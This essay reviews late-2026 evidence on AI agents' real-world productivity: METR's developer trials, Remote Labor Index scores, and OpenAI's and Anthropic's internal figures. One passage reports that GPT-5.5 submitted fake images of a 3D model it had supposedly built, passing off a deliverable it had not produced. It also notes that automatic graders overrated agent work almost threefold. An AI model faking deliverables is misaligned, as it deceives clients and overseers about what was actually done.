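Bowley objects to posts that present the 18% as a proven gain. Both of the second trial's confidence intervals include zero effect, and METR itself considers the data unreliable.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but AI only two. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

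The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is likely larger than its estimate. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the measured gain at 6% overall and estimates a gain of about 20% under assumptions about the missing work that deliberately favour AI.

The first trial had a milder version of the same problem. One of its developers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. The 19% slowdown may therefore have been too pessimistic even for early 2025.

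METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, which seems likely, but the trials can't show by how much. It has since tried a survey about speed and the value of the work produced, but warns that people struggle to answer such questions accurately (METR, 2026).

Neither trial measured how well the AI works on its own. A person chose the task, directed the AI and decided when the work was good enough, and the measured time included all of this. An agent that needs constant attention could still make its user faster.

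### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether an agent can replace a worker. It contains 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had done for paying clients, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

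The agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5%. Many failures were basic. Nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and one agent supplied an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The record has since risen quickly:

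| Period | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models aren't the only cause. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the July agents used a new scaffold in which a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files and sent the work back for changes until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, partly because its tokens cost more. US export controls cut its test short after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

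The 41.3% comes from Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the model ran at high effort. The announcement also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so even without the record holder, the best score was roughly eight times as high as a year earlier. Scaffolds and budgets explain some of the increase, but a client would presumably be happy with good work however the agent produced it.

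The index provides little evidence about software engineering in particular. Its designers left out back-end development, the programming behind a website or app, because it was hard to judge on their evaluation platform. They also left out teamwork and any job that requires talking to the client, which is how a freelancer can discover that instructions are unclear.

Clients would also still have to check the work, since an agent with a 41.3% success rate fails on most projects. The graders needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version. AI can't yet do the checking. In July, automatic graders overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model itself.

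Results from an ordinary workplace are less impressive than the November score. That month, Hong reported that Epoch AI had tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

AI companies can watch their agents do real work every day, but they also sell those agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that agents had completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

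Agents' success rates varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, which means running a finished model for users. OpenAI says people are "still central" to AI development. Its disclosure of the high failure rate may indicate that it wasn't only trying to advertise its agents.

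The staff chose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices probably changed between March and October. The doubling understates the agents' progress if the staff gave them harder work as they improved, and overstates it if the staff learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

Other company figures measure activity more than results. In September, OpenAI said that its research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this counts running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. CRUX's iPhone app experiment showed that running time can be a very poor guide to output.

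Anthropic stated in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The Argentine news site Infobae, which reported the filing, adds that each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to impress investors, but also a legal duty not to mislead them. Even if the figures are right, the amount of code is a bad measure of progress, especially when agents write wordier code than people. Anthropic's engineers also still direct and review much of the work.

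Anthropic separately estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside check on such claims. It found AI progress running at about twice its earlier pace, far below the 45-fold increase in code. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October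 2026*, 2026).

OpenAI's 46% is the closest of these measures to autonomy because it counts only tasks that agents finished unaided. But a person had to choose and describe each task, and the figure doesn't include the time people spent finding and repairing the other 54%.

### A lower level, a similar slope

OpenAI's two percentages also allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If the typical task took three hours and success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents rose from about 40 minutes in March to two and a half hours in October.

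That is one doubling every 3.7 months, almost the same as the 3.6 months reported for METR's automatically scored tasks. But METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, some 16 times as long as two and a half hours.

The close match in growth rates is partly luck. With a steeper or flatter curve, the doubling time could easily be anywhere from three to five months, and the two sets of tasks have little in common. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, have also risen steeply. So there is much stronger evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do on the job than that they exaggerate how fast agents are improving.

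If both trends continued, a 16-fold gap would amount to four doublings, or a little over a year of progress, which would leave little time to prepare. This estimate assumes that real tasks are only harder versions of the tested ones. But scores of 79% on checking training runs and 25% on writing inference code suggest that agents may take much longer to master some kinds of work than others.
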